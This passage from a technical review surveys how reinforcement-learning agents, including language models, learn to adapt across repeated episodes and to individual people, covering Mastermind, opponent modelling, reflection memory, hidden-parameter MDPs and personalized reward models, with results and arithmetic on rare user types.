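The difference is largest on Mastermind, where an episode allows only three guesses. An agent has little chance unless it uses its earlier episodes, which can give it feedback on six guesses before the third episode begins. On Maze, most of the improvement came from ordinary RL. Ordinary RL also produced most of the increase in exploration. After a failed first episode, the untrained model visited 1.64 new states in the second, the RL agent 4.11 and ORBIT's agent 4.69.

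Lin and colleagues also trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first, where the 14-billion model sometimes did worse. This fits the idea that they use the first attempt to gather information. The largest model matched GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model at the time. But in this size comparison, Lin and colleagues picked the checkpoint of each model with the highest third-episode success on the test games, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

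The "unseen" tasks were also less new to the model here than they were for AdA. The RL training did not include Maze or Mastermind, but the pretraining data surely included text about both. Mastermind also resembles Wordle, since both require combining clues from several guesses.

### MAGE: learning an opponent's habits

In a competitive game, the unknown part of the task may be the opponent. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to play three episodes against the same opponent without being told its strategy. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the training opponents used tree search, favoured certain patterns or moved at random. In Kuhn Poker, a game with three cards, the opponents were cautious, aggressive or in between.

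MAGE rewards each episode for its improvement on the previous one. With $R(\tau_n)$ the reward of episode $n$ and $R(\tau_0)=0$, the sum over a trial is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1})\big) = R(\tau_N).$$

A loss is worth −10, a draw 0 and a win 10. If an agent loses, draws and then wins, its improvements are −10, 10 and 10, which add up to 10, the reward of the last episode. Without discounting, early losses don't lower this total, so the agent can explore without penalty in every episode but the last. In practice, training discounts later episodes, so the early rewards don't cancel exactly.

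MAGE's agent reached a success rate of 67.2% against a tree-search opponent in noughts and crosses, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. In Kuhn Poker, MAGE and GiGPO both reached 65.6%, but even an untrained model reached 64.8%, so training had almost no room to improve the result.

Yang and colleagues also tested unseen opponents. Against a much stronger tree search, MAGE's agent drew 81.2% of its games at first and 100% by the final episode. In Kuhn Poker, it reached the theoretical limit of 50.8% against a near-optimal opponent. These good results show sound defence more than strategic adaptation, because a near-optimal opponent has hardly any weaknesses to discover and the stronger tree search is a better version of a training opponent. A new opponent with an unfamiliar weakness would test adaptation more directly.

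In Yang and colleagues' tests, MAGE also solved 100% of Webshop tasks within its allotted attempts, against 70.3% for LaMer. Jiang and colleagues reported 89.1% for LaMer within three attempts in their own tests. The two groups used different settings, and their figures for LaMer differ by about 19 points. That difference is larger than LaMer's 14-point lead over ordinary RL in Jiang and colleagues' tests, and nearly as large as MAGE's 20-point lead over ordinary RL in Yang and colleagues' tests.

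### Should the agent keep notes or the full record?

LaMer worked best with reflections alone. On MineSweeper, it solved 80.5% of boards with only reflections in memory, 69.5% with only the record of past attempts, and 74.4% with both. On Sokoban, it solved 34.8% with only the record, which is worse than ordinary RL.

Untrained reflections are less reliable. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that reflecting improved performance on an open-ended task, but 85% of the new attempts repeated the original kind of mistake. A simple instruction to try again worked about as well as some of the reflection prompts. *DecompGym* (2026), which asks models to design optimization algorithms, found that the benefit of reflection shrank with more attempts. Models that reflected solved 963 model-problem pairs within three attempts, a number that took ten attempts to reach without reflection.

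In Li and colleagues' games, Kimi K3 did better with the full record than with written lessons, but Opus 5 did not do so consistently. A lesson can turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and wrote notes ruling out many others, including one that would have worked. With the full record, the model could have reconsidered. LaMer's training should discourage such notes, because a reflection that leads to another failure earns no reward.

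Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, trained only the model that writes the lessons. This writer reads several attempts by a second, fixed model and rewrites that model's instructions for new tasks of the same type. On two kinds of ALFWorld chore left out of training, the success rates were 42.4% and 34.6% with an untrained writer that saw three attempts at a time, and 49.2% and 42.5% with the trained writer. A writer trained on MiniHack, a grid-based game, transferred only partly to ALFWorld. With five attempts at a time, it raised success on heating tasks from 21.9% to 40.6% but lowered it slightly on two other kinds of chore. With three, it did worse than the untrained writer on all six kinds.

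Two other 2026 projects extend the same idea. *Meta-TTL* uses the outer loop to improve the instructions for rewriting the agent's prompt between episodes, and never changes the model's weights. *RubricEM* trains reflections for long research reports, which another model has to judge because there is no simple test of success.

### How many kinds of task does this take?

LaMer and MAGE mostly train on many instances of one environment at a time. ORBIT's 2,560 training instances come from only five games, and Lin and colleagues leave the effect of adding games to future work. MAGE varies the opponents within a single game. An agent trained against only one tree-search opponent did slightly better against that opponent than an agent trained against varied opponents, but adapted more slowly to a stronger version of it. This result supports varying the opponents in training, but is little evidence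 on whether adding more games would help.

LatentGym has the closest thing to a test of the number of kinds. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one game, on four games, and on three games with the fourth held out. The figures are total rewards over ten rounds with a shared hidden rule:

| Test game | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on this game only | Trained on all four |
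|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 6.28 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 7.25 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.80 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 7.19 | 9.54 |

In a word ladder, the player turns one word into another through a chain of words. In the secretary game, the player sees 20 candidates one at a time and must immediately decide whether to accept each one.

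Adding three other games to the training raised the reward by 19% on average. But agents trained only on the other three games got just 3% to 38% of the improvement that came from training on the test game alone. Some of that improvement may be better play in general, since Mittal and colleagues did not compare these agents with ones trained on single rounds of the same three games. Three kinds of game were apparently too few to teach a general method of finding hidden rules.

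Studies of ordinary tool use, such as searching the web or querying a database, have used more training environments. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with slower progress after 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, though the second step added fewer environments. Both experiments support training on a variety of environments, but neither measured improvement over repeated attempts, so they don't show how much variety a model needs to learn to adapt.

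ORBIT's large gains on Mastermind suggest that a pretrained model may need far fewer kinds of task than a network trained from scratch. Pretraining has already exposed the model to many games and enabled it to process its own history, so reinforcement learning may only have to teach it to use that history. A direct test would train copies of the same model on 5, 50 and 500 kinds of game, keep the total number of episodes fixed, and measure how much each copy improves between its first and third attempts at a new kind of game.

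## What follows for agents that serve different people or work in different places?

In the games that researchers use to test language-model agents, the hidden part of a task is a rule or an opponent's strategy. For an agent that works for people, the hidden part is often a person's preferences or habits. A robot chef may cook well and still not know that one customer hates coriander, or that another keeps the knives in the bottom drawer. If each customer counts as a task, the number of training tasks is the number of people the agent has to meet before it can serve a new customer well.

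### A person as a short list of hidden numbers

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, gave this idea a formal version. A hidden-parameter MDP (HiP-MDP) is a family of MDPs that share their states, actions and rewards but differ in a few numbers $\theta_b$:

$$\theta_b \sim P_\Theta, \qquad s' \sim T(s' \mid s, a, \theta_b).$$

Here $b$ labels one member of the family, $P_\Theta$ is the distribution of the hidden numbers, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris had machines and tools in mind, such as bats of different weights and cars that handle differently. They assume that $\theta_b$ stays fixed for the whole task and that the agent knows when a new task begins.

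In their version only the dynamics vary. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) adds hidden parameters for the reward, which people require, since two customers can want different things from the same kitchen. What the agent has to infer, and from what evidence, depends on the setting:

| Task | Hidden parameters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Response to each treatment | Test results after treatment |
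| Customer | Preferences | Choices, ratings, complaints |
| Partner | Habits and strategy | The partner's moves |
| Machine or building | Local dynamics, such as weight or heat loss | The effect of each action |

Preferences are harder to adapt to because rewards are harder to collect. A blood test can measure the effect of each treatment without relying on the patient's feedback, but a diner doesn't give the chef a numerical score after each step.

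### Simulated patients and machines

In *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017) applied the framework to HIV treatment in simulated patients. Every five days, the agent sees six blood markers and prescribes one of two classes of drug, both, or neither. Twenty-two hidden parameters, such as rates of infection and cell death, determine how the patient responds. Killian and colleagues created each patient by adding random noise to the parameters' standard values, and discarded patients whose simulated physiology became unstable.

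A neural network learned to predict the next blood test from the current one, the treatment and a five-number description of the patient. It trained on 500 courses of treatment for each of five patients. For a new patient, the method collected one exploratory course, fitted the five numbers, adjusted the network's weights, then trained a treatment policy inside the resulting model. Because it adjusts the weights, the method is not purely context-based. After that single course, its policy was better than those of all the comparison methods. A model that ignored differences between patients did worse, and a model trained on the new patient alone was useless.

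Each course lasts 1,000 days, so the training data amount to 2.5 million patient-days, or about 6,800 years. Killian and colleagues point out that hospitals already hold extensive records, which could replace those courses. But the new patient would still have to go through the exploratory course, which begins with random prescriptions and lasts almost three years.

In the same study, Killian and colleagues tested their method on different versions of an acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint that has to swing its tip above a certain height. They varied the links' masses and lengths, and trained on data from eight simulated versions. On a new version, their method found an optimal policy after one episode, while the other model-based methods needed two. Knowing the family of machines therefore saved at most 400 steps, much less than one might expect from the HIV result.

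### A robot among simulated pedestrians

A robot should keep further away from patients in a care home than from staff in an office. Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022), in *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, treat this as a problem for PEARL. In one of their tests, a robot crosses a room among five simulated pedestrians, and its reward is a weighted sum of five parts:

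$$R = w_g R_g + w_c R_c + w_s R_s + w_a R_a + w_v R_v .$$

These cover progress towards the target, collisions, closeness to people, how noticeable the robot's approach is, and its speed in front of people. Each random set of weights is a task, so the hidden parameters describe what a place requires rather than what an individual wants.

Ballou and colleagues trained on 100 sets of weights and tested on 20 others, with 200 steps of exploration on each and five training runs. They found that some components of PEARL's $z$ carried no information, a failure known as posterior collapse. Adding a layer that spreads each component over several inputs to the policy partly made up for this and raised the average return by about 40. With or without the layer, PEARL's return was about 170 higher than that of an ordinary agent trained from scratch on the same 200 steps.

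At each of those steps, the robot received its exact reward, which a simulator can calculate from distances and speeds. In a care home, somebody would have to choose the reward weights first, and could then give them directly to the policy. Ballou and colleagues envisage a different use, in which staff quickly try out several reward functions and keep the one that produces suitable behaviour. That would be helpful, but the robot would not be learning from how residents react to it.

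Exploration is another worry. PEARL explores by acting on a $z$ drawn at random, so for its 200 exploration steps the robot may act as if it were in a place where collisions hardly matter. Ballou and colleagues did not report how often the robot bumped into anyone during those steps.

### Partners who are strangers

A partner reacts to what the agent does, so a fixed description of the partner may not be enough. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits the latent context into two parts. One describes the partner's lasting character, and the other describes its current state, such as how many times in a row the agent has just given way. The method, MeLIBA, trains its encoder by predicting the partner's future actions.

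In the Treasure Hunt game, two players collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks, earning 1 point for each correct delivery. One kind of partner collects only the first colour, another only the second, and a third alternates. The agent does best by working out which partner it has and collecting the other coins. MeLIBA scored about 10 points, RL² 7.7 and a policy that doesn't adapt 1.3, averaged over three seeds.

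All the partners were short programs, and the agent met the same three in training and testing. The result shows that an agent can learn to tell familiar partners apart, not that it can cope with new ones. MAGE was tested with unseen opponents, but those were programs too.

Researchers have tested a simpler approach with real people. When two copies of an agent train together on one map, they can settle on a private convention, such as one always going up and the other down, that a stranger doesn't know. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes, counters this by training the agent with a varied population of simulated partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train the agent only with a copy of itself and vary the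 map. A convention tied to one map then stops working, so the agent has to learn something more general.

Jha and colleagues used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, with a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. After 3 billion training steps, their agent played with 80 people recruited online, 40 in each of two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, the best specialised method, both of which had trained in those kitchens. The participants still rated it a better partner than either. It also bumped into them least often, and the researchers suggest that keeping out of the way is a general habit that works with almost anyone.

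This is good evidence that training without human data can prepare an agent for real people, but not that the agent learns about an individual. A newly sampled agent joined for each round, and nobody measured whether it improved as it got to know its partner.

### Preferences: large gains with simulated people, small ones with real people

Companies usually train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The usual model gives an answer the same score for everybody. If 60% of people want detail and 40% want brevity, it will favour detail for all of them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a latent variable $z$ for the user:

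$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{e^{r(A,z)}}{e^{r(A,z)} + e^{r(B,z)}} ,$$

where $r(A,z)$ is the score of answer $A$ for that user. An encoder infers $z$ from a few of the user's earlier choices, which take the place of transitions as the context. The method is called VPL.

Poddar and colleagues simulated all their users, and call the lack of realistic data a key limitation. In one test, one user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. A version with four users added two more such criteria. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, later tested VPL on real people. Their PRISM data come from 1,287 people with about six conversations each, and their Reddit data from 40 people who each compared thousands of pairs of summaries. They trained on half the people and tested on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The figures are the percentages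 of choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Test | People | Same reward for all | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, Poddar and colleagues | Simulated | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Four users, Poddar and colleagues | Simulated | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| New PRISM users, Cai and colleagues | Real | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| New Reddit users, Cai and colleagues | Real | 67.8 | 67.7 |

VPL's advantage disappeared with real people. The two groups used different language models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their simulated users disagreed, so a shared reward model could do little better than chance. Real people agree about many answers, and they don't follow one criterion consistently.

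Real people also supply little data. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that posterior collapse can occur in VPL when each user provides few choices. The model then does not use $z$ and applies the same reward to everyone. This would explain the PRISM result, although Cai and colleagues did not check for it.

Newer methods make the inference easier by assuming that people differ only in how they weigh a few shared criteria:

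$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y) ,$$

where $\phi_k$ scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this form, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution over a new user's weights from a few examples. Cai and colleagues found that two criteria were enough and that more brought no noticeable gain. Since the number of tasks an agent needs can grow steeply with the dimension of the task space, a description with two numbers should also require fewer people in training, but they did not vary the number of people to test this.

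### Why people are harder than goals on a half-circle

A program can generate a million goal positions in a second. AdA had a pool of 25 billion tasks, while PRISM, a large preference dataset, has 1,287 usable people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves for reward models that more answers from each person can't make up for having too few people, as is also true of tasks in general. Its error bound is lowest when every example comes from a newly drawn rater. A method such as VPL can't use a new rater for every example, because its encoder needs several answers from the same person.

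Individuals also have limited patience. PEARL's two adaptation episodes took 400 steps. A customer who rates one dinner a day would need more than a year to give that many ratings, and the agent would choose some of those dinners as experiments. Meta-training will teach the agent to limit this burden only if the first episodes count towards its return and the reward includes the customer's annoyance. This follows from the objective, but none of these studies measured how much exploration real people will tolerate.

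People also change without announcing it, which breaks both assumptions of the HiP-MDP. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes an extension in which the hidden parameters can change between episodes. An encoder like PEARL's, which gives old and new evidence equal weight, would adjust slowly. If it had seen 100 equally informative signs that a customer likes spicy food, and the customer then developed a stomach complaint, it would need 100 signs of the new preference to move its estimate halfway. If older evidence lost 10% of its weight with each new observation, seven signs would be enough. But the agent could then never be more certain than ten observations allow, even about a customer who hasn't changed in years.

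### Simulated populations

Developers who can't recruit thousands of people usually simulate them. They can vary the weights in a reward function, as Ballou and colleagues did, or the physiology of a simulated patient. They can also train other agents to act as partners, as FCP does and as AdA's developers did for its two-player version. Simulation supplies any number of individuals cheaply and without hurting anyone.

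However, a simulated population varies only in ways its designers thought of. Random weights on five concerns can produce any number of pedestrians' rules, but never a resident who is frightened by the robot's voice. As with Meta-World's random object positions, the result may be many individuals of only a few kinds. Simulated people also tend to be too consistent. To allow for this, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the users' answers at test time, and VPL still beat the shared reward model when a quarter of the answers were wrong. But random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones, such as those of a person who is always more generous in the evening, because random mistakes cancel out over enough questions.

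The Overcooked and PRISM results differ on how much this matters, possibly because both players in Overcooked want to deliver soup, so most of what makes a good partner is the same for everyone. With preferences, the differences between people are everything the agent has to learn, so an agent trained in a simulation that gets them wrong learns the wrong preferences.

### The customer nobody sampled

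Suppose 1% of people belong to a type that needs different treatment, such as customers with a rare allergy. The chance that 100 randomly chosen people include none of them is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With 300 people it is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

The problem will barely change the average score. If the agent succeeds with 90% of ordinary customers and 20% of the rare type, its overall success rate is 89.3%. A separate test group of 100 people also has a 37% chance of including no one of the rare type, in which case the developer won't see these failures.

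There may also be many such types. If 20 of them each make up 1% of the population, a training group of 100 people will miss about seven of these types on average, so about 7% of future customers will belong to a type missing from the training data. Training on 300 people reduces that share to about 1%.

Even a type that was present in training is at a disadvantage if it is rare, because the agent initially assigns it a low probability. Suppose a type makes up 1% of customers, and each of a customer's answers is four times as probable if the customer belongs to it. The probability that the customer belongs to that type rises from 1% to 39% after three answers and 72% after four. For a type that makes up half the population, one such answer raises the probability to 80%. A Bayes-optimal agent can still take longer to understand unusual people, because Bayes-optimality is defined by average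 performance over everyone.

All of this is arithmetic, and measuring it in real people is difficult. For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, Cai and colleagues' method predicted only about 38% of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing. Much of that shortfall could be due to chance rather than to the method neglecting minorities. If a model were right 65% of the time for every person, and each person supplied ten test choices, the worst tenth would average about 37%. The Reddit data have far more choices per person, but each test group has only 20 people, so the worst tenth is two people.

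Cai and colleagues tried to help these users by giving more weight in training to people whose choices the model predicts badly. Accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth rose from 37.2% to 37.9%, a difference no larger than the variation between splits.

### Asking, treating everyone alike, or fine-tuning

An agent can find out whether a customer likes coriander by asking. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a reward model was right 59.8% of the time with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth brought no further gain. The choice of questions also matters, because a question that everybody would answer the same way reveals nothing about the individual. VPL can select the questions likely to be most informative about $z$, which halved the number it needed in a simulated control task. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), new users compare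 a few designs, chosen to show which earlier users they most resemble, and the system predicts their taste from a mixture of those users. This will probably work badly for someone unlike any earlier user.

Asking people works for things they know about themselves. But a patient can't say how quickly a drug will clear a virus, and few people could describe their own habits well enough to help a partner in Overcooked.

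Another option is a single policy for everyone. Personalisation can add at most the difference between the best policy for each person and the best shared policy. If 90% of people prefer the same answer, a shared model can be right 90% of the time, and perfect knowledge of each person adds only 10 percentage points. If 60% do, it could add 40. In Treasure Hunt, where the partner's favourite colour changes what the agent should do, a policy that didn't adapt lost most of the available points. On PRISM, however, a shared reward model did as well as VPL, so it makes sense to measure how much people's needs differ before building an encoder to infer them. Where mistakes are serious, a shared policy can also be cautious. For example, a care-home robot could keep the distance that suits the most nervous resident, though this would make some trips slower.

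The remaining option is to fine-tune for each person. Cai and colleagues fine-tune only the two weights $w_{u,k}$. Their method learns starting values for these weights, as MAML does for a whole network, then takes one gradient step on a new user's choices. For new PRISM users, it was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the shared model, which isn't personalised, and 63.1% for fine-tuning without the meta-learned start. So for these real people, fine-tuning improved on the shared model only with meta-learning, and by less than one point.

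An agent can be fine-tuned more heavily for a place than for a person, provided the place can be simulated. Jha and colleagues trained copies of their Overcooked agent for another 100 million steps in one kitchen. The copies worked better with new simulated partners there, but worse in other kitchens. Their simulator runs that many steps in about ten minutes, while a real robot that acts ten times a second would need almost four months.
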